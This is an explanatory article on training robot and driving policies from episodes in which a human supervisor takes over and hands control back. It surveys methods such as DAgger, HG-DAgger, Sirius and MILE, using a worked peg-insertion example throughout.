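# Taking turns at the controls: how learned policies are trained when a human can take over and hand back within an episode

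## What it means for a human and a policy to take turns

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that picks a machine's next action from what the machine currently observes. Learned policies, which engineers fit to data, now drive cars, move robot arms and operate web browsers. While a policy runs, a person often watches, ready to intervene. If the policy goes wrong, the person takes over for a while and then hands control back, and the policy continues the same attempt. Engineers can train the next version of the policy on recordings of these attempts, but the recordings are awkward training data because each one mixes the policy's actions with the human's.

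An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. A takeover happens when a human starts choosing the actions in place of the policy during an episode. Most papers call this an "intervention". A handback happens when control returns to the policy before the episode ends. An episode in which both the human and the policy acted is a mixed episode, and each unbroken stretch under one controller is a segment.

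In the peg episode, an invented example, a robot arm has to insert a peg into a hole. The policy starts, and at step 8 it mistakenly lets the peg tilt in the gripper, with no dramatic effect at first. A person watching takes over at step 12 and hands back control after step 15. The policy finishes the insertion, and a reward of 1 arrives at step 20. The reward at every other step is 0. The episode has three segments: the policy's from step 1 to 11, the human's from 12 to 15, and the policy's again from 16 to 20.

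### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, where the arm, the peg and the hole are), a set of actions (small motions of the gripper), a rule for how likely each next state is, and a reward, which is a number given at each step. "Markov" means that how likely each next state is depends only on the present state and action. The task reward, which scores the task itself, is often as simple as in the peg episode, with 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise.

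A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return from a given step is the reward at that step, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after, and so on. In the peg episode, γ is 0.95. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return.

That search relies mainly on two functions. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a method for training robots from takeovers, gives the standard definitions. The value function V(s) is the expected return from following a given policy from state s onward. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the machine takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Neither function is known exactly for a real robot, so the learner estimates them, usually with a neural network. This estimate is called the critic.

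*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) uses a common method to train a critic. For each recorded step, the critic's estimate moves towards the reward at that step plus γ times its estimate for the next state and the action the policy would take there. Over many passes, a reward at the end of an episode comes to affect the estimates for earlier actions.

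A state's value is always defined for a particular policy. The tilted peg at step 11 may have a low value if the policy has to finish alone and a high value if a person is ready to help, even though the physical state is the same.

### The gate

The gate, written g, settles at each step who acts. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, a method for learning to drive from human corrections, combine the two controllers like this:

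executed action = g · (human's action) + (1 − g) · (policy's action)

Because g is either 1 or 0, one of the formula's two terms is always zero, so the formula selects one term rather than averaging the two. In the peg episode, g is 1 at steps 12 to 15 and 0 at every other step. The executed policy is the behaviour that results from the policy, gate and human together. It can succeed on tasks where the learned policy alone would fail, so a success rate measured with a person available to take over applies to the executed policy and may overstate how well the learned policy performs alone.

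In Kelly and colleagues' version, the human's action depends on the full state, while the policy's depends only on an observation of it, because a driver sees and hears things that the car's sensors miss. Their gate is 1 whenever the state is outside a "permitted set" that nobody has to write down, namely the states that the human judges safe.

This arrangement is human-gated: the person decides when to take over. In a machine-gated arrangement, the system decides when to call the person. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) splits the machine's decision into two rules. The rule for calling the human can use only the state and the policy's proposed action, because the human has not acted yet. The rule for keeping the human on can also compare the human's action with the policy's. Which rule applies depends on who already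 has control, so the gate cannot be a function of the state alone. The same state may have g = 0 when the policy is heading into trouble and g = 1 when the human is steering out of it.

### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

Behaviour cloning is a simpler method that doesn't use takeovers. A policy is trained by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions of a skilled person doing the task, and then runs on its own. The method's weakness is that the policy's own actions determine which states it reaches next.

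*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem in a small drone that had to fly through a forest. Human pilots avoid trees early, so most of their recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The cloned controller was slightly worse than the pilots and ended up closer to trees, heading straight at them. It then needed to make a hard turn, which the recordings never showed.

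Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let an episode have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let J stand for the expected total cost. Suppose that the clone disagrees with the expert with probability ε, measured on the states that the expert visits. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

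One factor of T counts the steps at which the clone can make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can affect, because after a single mistake the clone may be somewhere unfamiliar and incur the full cost at each step until the episode ends. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200. The bound is tight, meaning that a clone does this badly on some tasks.

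Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recordings. That policy then runs and makes mistakes, and the expert labels every state it visits with the action the expert would have taken. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains, and repeats the cycle, finally keeping the policy that did best in validation. Optionally, the expert's action replaces the policy's at each step with probability β, which shrinks over the rounds. This helps because the first few policies tend to reach states that will not matter later.

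After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

In this bound, ε is instead the average error of the best single policy available, measured on all the states that the learner's policies visited. The new term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost even if the expert takes over immediately afterward and acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when a single mistake is irrecoverable, and the extra cost then grows quadratically again.

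Later theory weakened the contrast between the two methods. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, querying the expert gives no advantage over plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that cloning can reach linear growth from demonstrations alone if the expert is deterministic, the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Without further assumptions, labels on the learner's own states cannot improve on that. The analysis mainly assumes that the policy class contains one that matches the expert exactly.

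This apparent case against involving the expert carries over badly to robot arms and steering wheels. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the results behind it require the learner to match the expert's exact action nearly always. A program can do that with chess moves or words, but not with a steering angle, where every prediction is off by a little. For continuous actions, they proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic, even in a system that damps out disturbances on its own.

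A policy can get around this result by committing to a short run of actions at once (action chunking), or by drawing its actions from a more complicated distribution, as diffusion policies do. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states also help. It is less clear how much of chunking's success in practice comes from reducing these errors. The experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) suggest that compounding errors matter but do not alone explain why robots do better with longer runs. But if the physical system may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings avoids exponential growth in error in the worst case.

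DAgger normally collects more data than cloning does, so the most useful comparison between them holds the number of labels fixed. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) makes this comparison for a robot that retrieves objects from a pile. With 26,373 labels on states that the teacher visited, the policy succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. With the same number of labels on states that the learner visited, it succeeded in 87.8%. Roughly four times as many labels on the teacher's states raised success to only 78.8%. So which states are labeled can matter more than how many labels there are. But the teacher here was a program, which can compute the right action in any state without taking the controls.

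### From labels to takeovers

People struggle to give correct commands when those commands have no effect. In Ross and colleagues' drone experiments, the pilot moved a joystick while the drone flew under its own policy and ignored the input. Pilots turned too hard because they could not see what their commands would have done, and they reacted late when the drone behaved unexpectedly. The team drew a line on the video to show where the joystick was pointing, and let pilots label a replay at a third of the speed. For safety, pilots could also take over or force an emergency landing when the drone was about to crash. These interventions left gaps in the data because the drone no longer visited the worst states, but DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

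Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared two ways of teaching a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Ten students did the teaching. In the first condition, they steered the arm by remote control for all 60 demonstrations. In the second, they steered for 20, then watched half-speed video of the learned policy making 40 more attempts and marked what it should have done. Policies from the first condition succeeded about 60% of the time, and those from the second about 40%.

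Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own steering through the labelling screen. Their labels correlated with their original steering at 0.60 for rotation but only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. Bad labels were probably not the only problem, because the policy's mistakes also led it into states that needed more complicated corrections, which are harder to learn. The comparison is with complete demonstrations, so it is evidence against labelling but does not show that takeovers do any better.

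DAgger's coin toss does not fix this. It lets some of the human's actions through, but control keeps switching between human and policy, and the machine seems to the human to lag. Kelly and colleagues compare this with aviation, where a pilot's successive overcorrections can set an aircraft oscillating. Their method instead lets the human take full control, keep it without interruption and decide when to give it back. The policy then learns from the human's actions during those stretches. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) still raises the same objection to constant switching.

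Takeovers lose some of the coverage that labels provide. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats labels, requests for help and takeovers as separate routes that trade off coverage, safety and expert effort. In the peg episode, an expert labelling as in DAgger would supply the right action for all twenty steps, including step 8, where the mistake happened, whereas the takeover supplies human actions only for steps 12 to 15.

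### Where taking turns shades into something else

*CubeDAgger* (2025) gives pseudocode for the whole family of methods that descend from DAgger. One line leaves open how the executed action is determined from the expert's action and the policy's. Taking turns is one way to determine it, and requires a gate that is either 0 or 1 and switches in both directions within an episode.

Labelling without control fails the test, because g stays at 0 however many labels the person provides. If the coin toss is on, g changes at random, so the timing of a switch is unrelated to how well the policy was doing. In the set-up of Rigter and colleagues, the system picks one controller, human or automatic, for a whole episode, so g never changes within it. An emergency stop fails because control is never handed back. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019), the stop ends the episode and resets the machine. Under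 that rule, the peg episode would have ended at step 12 with no reward.

A veto is closer to taking turns. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a program play Atari games, block any catastrophic move and substitute a safe one. Formally, each veto is a one-step takeover followed by an immediate handback, but the person only averts disasters and never has to be good at the game.

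Blending is the hardest case to place. Here both parties act at once, and the machine executes a weighted mixture of their commands. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, use the formula

executed action = (1 − α) · (human's action) + α · (policy's action)

where α, the policy's share, can be anything from 0 to 1 while the human is intervening. If α is 0 throughout the intervention, the result is an ordinary takeover.

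The average of two sensible actions may not be sensible. If the human steers left round a post and the policy steers right, the averaged action goes into the post. The method therefore adjusts α from moment to moment, separately for horizontal motion, vertical motion and rotation, since operators rarely steer all three together. The policy's share rises when its command points the same way as the human's and when the current situation resembles its training data. It falls when the human pushes harder. The method averages each new value with the previous one so that control does not jump. With practised demonstrators, α averaged 0.50 during interventions, so the human and the policy were sharing control.

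The learner trains on the blended action, and the resulting policies, running alone, did better than policies trained on ordinary takeovers. After five rounds of corrections on a real arm, they stowed a can in a cupboard in 70% of trials, against 40% for the takeover policies, and scooped almonds in 50%, against 15%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the cupboard result is a difference of six successes, and the demonstrators were two of the paper's authors. In simulation, with 100 trials each, the gaps were smaller, at 27% against 19% on one task and 12% against 5% on another. The policies tied at about 90% on the easiest task.

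Fourteen novices also tried both methods on the real arm. They finished faster with blending and spent fewer steps intervening, but did not report a lighter workload or a smoother feel. Policies trained on the novices' data were better with blending in three of four comparisons, though the gains were smaller than with the authors' data.

It is only partly clear why blending helps. Smith and colleagues found that the arm's motion changed less abruptly at the start and end of an intervention, and that corrected movements stayed closer to ones already in the training data. On a simulated coffee-making task, ordinary takeovers reached 5% after three rounds, a constant half-and-half mixture reached 15%, and the adjustable version reached 27%, so even crude mixing seems to help. However, the arm was hard to steer with the constant mixture because it took more than a second to follow the person's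 command closely, compared with a fifth of a second with the adjustable version.

The human still chooses when a blended intervention starts and ends, so the learner can get as much information from its timing as from a takeover's. The motions themselves are harder to interpret. If the person at step 12 had shared control of the arm with the policy, the executed motions would not show how that person would have straightened the peg alone or what the policy would have done alone.

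## What a takeover tells the learner

The recording of the peg episode contains sixteen policy actions, four human actions and two changes of control. Nothing in the recording marks the mistake at step 8, and the reward at step 20 shows only that the human and the policy succeeded together. To infer more, the learner must assume something about the person, for example that they steered well, or that they would have stepped in earlier if anything had been wrong.

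Training methods differ mainly in what they assume about a takeover. Some copy the human's actions, and others also copy but give some steps more weight. Some treat the steps just before a takeover as bad and the steps the human left alone as good enough. Others treat the human's action as better than whatever the policy would have done instead.

### Copying the correction

HG-DAgger, the method of Kelly and colleagues, assumes only that the human's actions are right. It adds the human's steps to the initial demonstrations and retrains the policy by behaviour cloning. From the peg episode, it would keep the human's four steps as examples and discard the other sixteen.

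Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The first policy was cloned from 10,000 labelled steps, and each method then got up to 2,000 more labels per round for five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never crashed or left the road. The DAgger policy crashed once and left the road once, while the cloned policy crashed once and left the road six times. There were only five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues treat this result as a reason for more testing rather than as proof.

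HG-DAgger uses the timing of takeovers to set a threshold for doubt, though not to train the policy. The policy is a group of neural networks, and doubt is measured by how much their outputs disagree. The method records the doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to get the threshold. The timing of takeovers did carry information about danger, since the simulated car crashed about twelve times as often per metre when it started in states above the threshold as when it started below it.

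A learner that only copies corrections may learn to recover from bad states without learning to avoid them. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the learner can go left or right at the start. Left leads to a state that the expert finds unacceptable, so the expert takes over there and demonstrates going left again. A policy that goes left both times has zero training error because it copies the demonstration, but it causes a takeover in every episode. A policy that goes right at the start never reaches the state with the demonstration, so it also has zero error, and corrections alone give the learner no reason to prefer it.

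HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations lessen this problem in practice because they show the task going well from the start, but it still occurs on real robots. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, point out that when people take over after an error, much of what they record is recovery, and a policy trained on a lot of this data is more likely to make recovery motions when nothing has gone wrong. In their experiments, operators wore a headset that drew the policy's next motions in the workspace, so they could take over before an error. Policies trained on these early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recoveries as those trained on late ones.

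The peg episode gives an HG-DAgger policy new examples of straightening a tilted peg but none for step 8, so the policy may tilt the peg and straighten it every time. With a preview, the person might have taken over at step 7, and the policy would then have had examples of keeping the peg upright to copy.

### Good enough until someone steps in

Spencer and colleagues try to learn from the steps that HG-DAgger discards. They assume that the person has a set of acceptable states and actions in mind. The person lets the policy run while it stays inside this set, even if they would have acted differently, and takes over to steer back as soon as it leaves.

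The learner fits a function Q(s, a), which here is a cost, so high values are bad. The policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Each recorded step puts a constraint on the function:

Q(s, a) ≤ B, if the policy acted and the human left it alone

Q(s, a) > B, if the policy acted shortly before a takeover

Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′, if the human chose a

The exact value of the threshold B does not matter, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. Training penalises each violation by its size, so a good-enough step with a Q value of B + 2 adds a penalty of 2. Unlike a critic's estimate, this Q does not predict future reward. It only has to place good-enough steps at or below B and bad steps above it, and give the human's action the lowest value.

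Suppose the learner counts the last four policy steps before a takeover as bad. In the peg episode, steps 1 to 7 are good enough, steps 8 to 11 are bad, and at steps 12 to 15 the human's action must score better than any alternative. Steps 16 to 20 are good enough again, because nobody took over a second time. The tilt at step 8 now counts against the policy, which could not happen if the learner only copied the human's actions.

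This depends heavily on the choice of four steps. The learner would have treated the tilt as acceptable with two steps, while with fifteen it would also have treated the seven sound steps at the beginning as bad. Spencer and colleagues used fifteen in their experiments because their controller planned fifteen steps ahead, which was longer than the driver's reaction time.

In those experiments, a one-tenth-scale model car had to take a sharp right turn. At each step the controller chose from 64 short manoeuvres, using a cost function that was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Every method began with the same very bad weights and one complete demonstration. Expert Intervention Learning consistently avoided collisions after 311 steps of human control, or about a minute of driving, while behaviour cloning still did not after 1,680 steps.

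HG-DAgger, however, needed only 223 human steps, so on the real car the extra constraints did not save the human any effort. They did make the driving smoother. After 24 rounds, a measure of abrupt steering was 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning, 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human. HG-DAgger's data consisted largely of sharp recoveries, and its policy weaved. In simulation, where a program acted as the expert, Expert Intervention Learning did better than HG-DAgger for the same number of expert steps.

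Spencer and colleagues also prove that the good and bad labels alone can be enough to train a policy. If the cost function is simple enough, repeated rounds of training produce a policy that stays in the acceptable region about as well as any policy of its kind can. An operator could provide those labels using only a stop button.

All of this assumes that a person's silence means approval, but they may have been slow or not paying attention. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a novice admitted they could have stepped in sooner when the robot had stopped moving. An experienced operator had deliberately given the robot time to explore. The same operator later thought one of their takeovers might have been unnecessary, because the robot seemed about to correct itself. If the person watching the peg had looked away and the policy had succeeded by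 luck, the learner would have labelled the tilt good enough.

Two simulations by Spencer and colleagues show how much the person's habits matter. In one, they varied how bad the driving had to be before the simulated expert stepped in. A very strict expert used many expert steps and kept the policy from reaching varied states, while a very lenient one taught it little. In the other, a racing game, the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking states. Both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues expect an inexperienced human to have a similar effect.

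### Giving some steps more weight

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that manipulation tasks have bottlenecks, such as getting a peg into a hole, where only a narrow range of motions works. They assume that people tend to take over as the robot approaches a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. If so, a takeover marks a part of the task that deserves extra practice.

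Intervention-weighted regression keeps all the data and draws half of each training batch from the human's steps and half from the policy's. The peg episode has four human steps and sixteen policy steps, so each human step would count four times as much as a policy step.

Why keep the policy's steps at all? Mandlekar and colleagues describe the human and the learner as alternately improving the same objective. Let p be the distribution of episodes that the current policy produces alone, q the distribution of the recorded episodes, and R an episode's return. By taking over, the human tries to increase

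E_q[log R] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average log return of the recorded episodes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the recorded behaviour has moved from the policy's own. The learner then clones the recorded data, and the cycle repeats. HG-DAgger trains only on human steps, which ignores the second term. The retrained policy can behave very differently from the one the person watched, and it may make new mistakes that nobody has corrected.

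The team compared the methods on two simulated tasks. Operators began with 30 demonstrations and then did three rounds of corrections, with the same amount of human data for each method:

| Training data and method | Threading a rod through a ring (one operator) | Loading a coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
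| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These figures average the best saved policy from each of a few training runs, so they probably overstate every method's performance somewhat. Still, the gap between the last two rows is large, and it comes mostly from how the methods use the data. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied their weighting to the data collected for HG-DAgger, the resulting policies reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee. Keeping the policy's steps without giving extra weight to the human steps gave only 74.7% on threading, so the method needs the extra weight as well as the policy's steps.

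One flaw remains. Step 8 is among the sixteen policy steps, so the learner copies the tilt too, if only with a low weight. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, deal with this in a system called Sirius. It divides the data into full demonstrations, takeovers, ordinary policy steps and policy steps shortly before a takeover. It then sets the share of training that each class should have and weights every example by

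w = desired share of its class ÷ actual share of its class

Takeovers get half of the total training weight, demonstrations keep their share of the dataset, steps shortly before a takeover get none, and ordinary policy steps get the rest. For example, if a dataset is 20% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 10% steps before takeovers and 60% ordinary policy steps, the respective weights per step are 1, 5, 0 and 0.5.

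Sirius also looks back fifteen steps, but for a different reason from Spencer and colleagues. The operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot made about fifteen moves in that time. With a shorter window of four steps, Sirius would give steps 8 to 11 of the peg episode a weight of zero, so the learner would ignore the tilt, whereas Expert Intervention Learning penalizes it.

On two simulated and two real assembly and packing tasks, Sirius had the highest success rates after three rounds. Liu and colleagues put its advantage over the best earlier methods at 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. Performance fell when they removed the special treatment of any one class, including the steps before takeovers, or when takeovers accounted for much more or much less than half of the training. The real-robot results come from a single training run per method and 32 trials. Each task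 also had only one operator, so the two-second window may suit that operator better than others.

Takeovers were also a good guide to which episodes to keep. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 episodes, about 15% of the data on one task and 30% on the other, and discarded the episodes with the fewest takeovers first. The policies did at least as well as those trained on all the data, and they trained twice as fast. Discarding the episodes with the most takeovers worked less well, even though those episodes contain the most mistakes.

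### Preferring the human's action to the policy's

A takeover can also supply a comparison, because a person who replaces the policy's action with their own presumably thinks theirs is better in that state. This is a weaker assumption than the one behind copying the person's actions, since a clumsy correction can still be an improvement. To make the comparison, the system has to keep running the policy in the background and record what it would have done.

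Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, turn each comparison into a loss. If a_h is the human's action and a_p is the policy's, the loss is

−log σ(β log π(a_h | s) − β log π(a_p | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability from its old action to the human's. The method also adds an ordinary cloning loss on the human's actions.

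Its main novelty is to apply the same preference to states that never occurred. Every ten steps, the system predicts the policy's path by repeating its current action, and draws that path on the screen. If the path ends in a crash, the person takes over. At each step of the takeover, the learner predicts the next few states that the policy's action would have led to, and records the human's action as better in all of those states too.

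If the policy would have kept pushing at step 12 of the peg episode, the predicted states show the peg tilting further and then jamming. For each of these states, the learner records that straightening is better than pushing. Ordinary takeover data would not include the jam, because the person stepped in before it happened. The better a person is at preventing bad states, the fewer of them such data contain.

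The number of predicted states, L, involves a trade-off. If J is the expected return, Cai and colleagues prove, for small β and with limits on how much action values and log-probabilities can vary, that

J(human) − J(policy) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

ε is the training error. δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those that the policy visits alone, and looking further ahead reduces it. δ_pref measures how far the recorded comparisons are from the ones a person would make in the predicted states, and looking further ahead increases it, since the right correction now may be wrong four steps later. In their driving simulator, L = 4 worked best.

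Five students with driving licences took part in the human experiments. After 10,000 steps of simulated driving, 2,900 of them under human control, the policy completed 76% of test routes without help. Proxy Value Propagation, a method that turns takeovers into values for a critic, reached 46% with 4,900 human-controlled steps. Intervention-weighted regression reached 23% with 5,200, and Expert Intervention Learning reached 1% with 6,900.

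That 1% is hard to compare with Spencer and colleagues' minute of driving, because their car chose from 64 ready-made manoeuvres using a handful of features, while this one had to set its steering and acceleration from 259 sensor values. The ranking also changes with the task. In a table-wiping simulation where a program acted as the expert, Expert Intervention Learning reached 53%, slightly ahead of intervention-weighted regression at 51%. Predictive Preference Learning reached 80% with less than a tenth of the expert steps.

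In tests that removed parts of the method, with a program as the expert, the full method completed 81% of driving routes, while cloning the expert's actions alone completed 42%. Copying the expert's action in the predicted states, without contrasting it with the policy's action, lowered completion to 36%, so the predicted states helped only when the two actions were compared. The comparisons could not replace cloning either, since success fell to 4% without the cloning loss.

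All of these experiments were in simulation, and Cai and colleagues assume that the human always knows and performs the best action. Jiang and colleagues have since used preferences on real robots, without imagined states. While the person steers, their system queries the policy every ten steps for its next thirty actions. It treats this plan as rejected and pairs it with the thirty actions the robot executed from the same state. The last plan displayed before the handback does not count as rejected, because the person seems to have accepted it. With five correction episodes per condition, a diffusion policy averaged 70.3% success with this method and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. X-VLA, a large pretrained policy that takes images and instructions, averaged 76.9% and 57.8%, respectively.

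### Modelling the decision to take over

These methods apply a fixed rule to the steps without a takeover, such as discarding them, treating them as approved or giving them a certain weight. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) instead models how a person decides whether to take over, so every step is evidence, including those where the person did nothing.

Their model is a probit model, a standard way of turning a difference in value into the probability of a yes-or-no choice. It starts with what the person would do if they took over. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume a noisy expert, who chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. The person cannot see the policy's next action in advance. They have to rely on a mental model of the robot, a guess at how likely it is to do each thing. They take over if their own action seems better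 than what they expect from the robot by enough to justify the effort:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a) − expected Q of the robot's action − c)

c stands for the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. Finally, the model averages this probability over the actions that the person might choose.

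Suppose, with invented numbers for the peg episode, that c is 1. At step 12, the person's action is worth 3 and they expect the robot's to be worth 0.5, so the bracket comes to 1.5 and the probability of a takeover is 93%. At step 5, the person's action is still worth 3, but the robot is doing well and the person expects its action to be worth 2.8, so the bracket comes to −0.8 and the probability is 21%.

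The learner doesn't know Q, but it turns out not to need it. Because the human's choices follow exp(Q), the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = log π_h(a | s) − log π_h(a′ | s)

π_h is the human's policy. The learner puts the policy it is training in the place of π_h and uses a second neural network for the mental model. One loss compares the predicted probability of a takeover with what the person actually did at each step. The other makes the policy imitate the human's actions during takeovers. The two count equally, and the learner throws the mental model away after training.

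At step 5, where the person did nothing, the first loss pushes down the predicted probability of a takeover. To lower it, the new policy has to score the robot's expected action nearly as highly as the action it scores highest. Inaction therefore moves the policy gently towards its old behaviour, while a takeover moves it away. The strength of the effect of inaction depends on c. If taking over is hard work, a person will put up with mediocre driving, so their doing nothing is weaker evidence that the robot was driving well.

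This interpretation of a person not taking over is more careful than "good enough", but it doesn't account for someone who isn't looking. Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned c for each task rather than measuring anyone's effort. Their values ranged from 3 in a lunar-landing game to 150 for pressing a button with a robot arm, partly because the log-probabilities have different scales.

They first tested MILE on that game and three simulated arm tasks: opening a drawer, pressing a button and inserting a peg. With fifteen episodes of data, it did best or tied for best on all four. But the setup favoured MILE, because the simulated humans decided when to step in according to MILE's own model. Luo and colleagues also simulate experts who step in when the policy's action is worth less than their own by some margin, but their method, RLIF, uses the takeover itself as a reward signal.

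The test with a real person is more convincing. A robot arm had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, with very little room for error. Its first policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not do the task. After four rounds of three episodes each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while HG-DAgger, intervention-weighted regression and Sirius barely improved. In a separate study with ten participants, who were in control for about 30–40% of the steps, MILE predicted takeovers better than both an ordinary neural-network classifier and a baseline that always predicted no takeover.

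Korkmaz and Bıyık name two weaknesses in MILE's model. It assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, and it considers only the current state, although people often wait to see whether a problem resolves itself. In the peg episode, the person did nothing from step 8 to step 11. MILE would count this as mild approval of those steps, which Sirius drops and Expert Intervention Learning marks as bad.

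In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) model how a situation develops before a takeover. In one version, they assume that the person sees the robot's behaviour getting steadily worse until the takeover. In another, they assume that the person sees it improve to a peak and then get worse. The learner estimates where the peak was while it learns the values, so nobody has to fix the number of bad steps in advance. Ideally, it would place the peak in the peg episode at step 7.

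Wang and Fitzgerald tested these ideas on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the corrected path with the robot's original plan was especially useful for inferring the person's goal, while comparing the steps before the takeover with one another was better for predicting corrections. Combining the two comparisons worked well for both tasks, even for people who were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used these values to train a robot.

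## When people take over, and how well they steer

Researchers often develop these methods with a program in place of the person, since a program can supervise thousands of episodes and a person would tire. The program needs a rule for when to take over and a policy for steering afterwards. If real people take over at different moments than the program does, or steer worse, a method that does well in simulation may fail with them.

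### The simulated supervisor

A common rule comes from Luo and colleagues, who used it to test RLIF. It compares two actions in the current state, the one that the learner's policy π is about to take and the one that the simulated person's policy π_exp would take. A reference critic, Q_ref, scores both:

P(takeover) = β, if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ

P(takeover) = 1 − β, otherwise

β is close to 1, for example 0.95, and the margin δ sets how much worse the policy's action must be before the person objects. The critic can be much better than π_exp, so the simulated person can be a good judge and a poor driver.

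This supervisor has no memory. In the peg episode, it would probably take over at step 8, when the policy tilts the peg, whereas the person waited until step 12. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model in MILE is more elaborate, but each of its decisions also depends only on the current state.

On a task where a simulated hand rotates a pen, RLIF's average score was 78 with a supervisor that followed the rule and 35 with one that took over at random moments. Luo and colleagues caution that the rule may not fully represent real people. They also had a person supervise a real robot arm, but measured how well the arm learned, not whether the person followed the rule.

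### Takeovers follow stalled progress

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested the rule against human behavior. Eight participants, all familiar with steering robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, giving 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. While the arm learned by trial and error, the participants watched it on two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. For each task, the team separately trained a strong reference policy and its critic, then used the critic's values, V* and Q*, to score what the people and the robot had done.

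The quality of the robot's current action was a poor predictor of whether someone would take over. The difference in value between the robot's action and the best available action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times. Recent progress was a better predictor, because V* had typically levelled off or fallen over the steps before a takeover. This held for every participant and every task.

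The way the team ran the study may explain part of the finding. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the team told them to do so, their behaviour is weaker evidence of what people do by default.

The team turned the finding into a gate that looks back k steps:

P(takeover) = p₁, if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ

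P(takeover) = p₀, otherwise

Here δ is a threshold for progress, and the two probabilities come from how often people took over. The best fit to the human data was k = 9 and δ = −0.158, with p₁ at about 0.6. Because δ is negative, the value has to fall by more than 0.158 in nine steps to set off this gate, and a plateau alone is not enough. The fitted version therefore describes people who step in when things are getting worse.

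In the peg episode, the value of a state is 0.95 to the power of the number of steps the reference policy would still need. At step 3 it needs 17 more steps, so the value is 0.42. If the peg has tilted so far by step 12 that the policy would need 30 more, the value is 0.21, about 0.2 lower than nine steps earlier, and the probability of a takeover is 0.6. At step 10, with the peg only slightly tilted and 18 steps to go, the value would be 0.40, compared with 0.38 at step 1. Because the value has not fallen over those nine steps, the gate would not react, even though the mistake happened at step 8.

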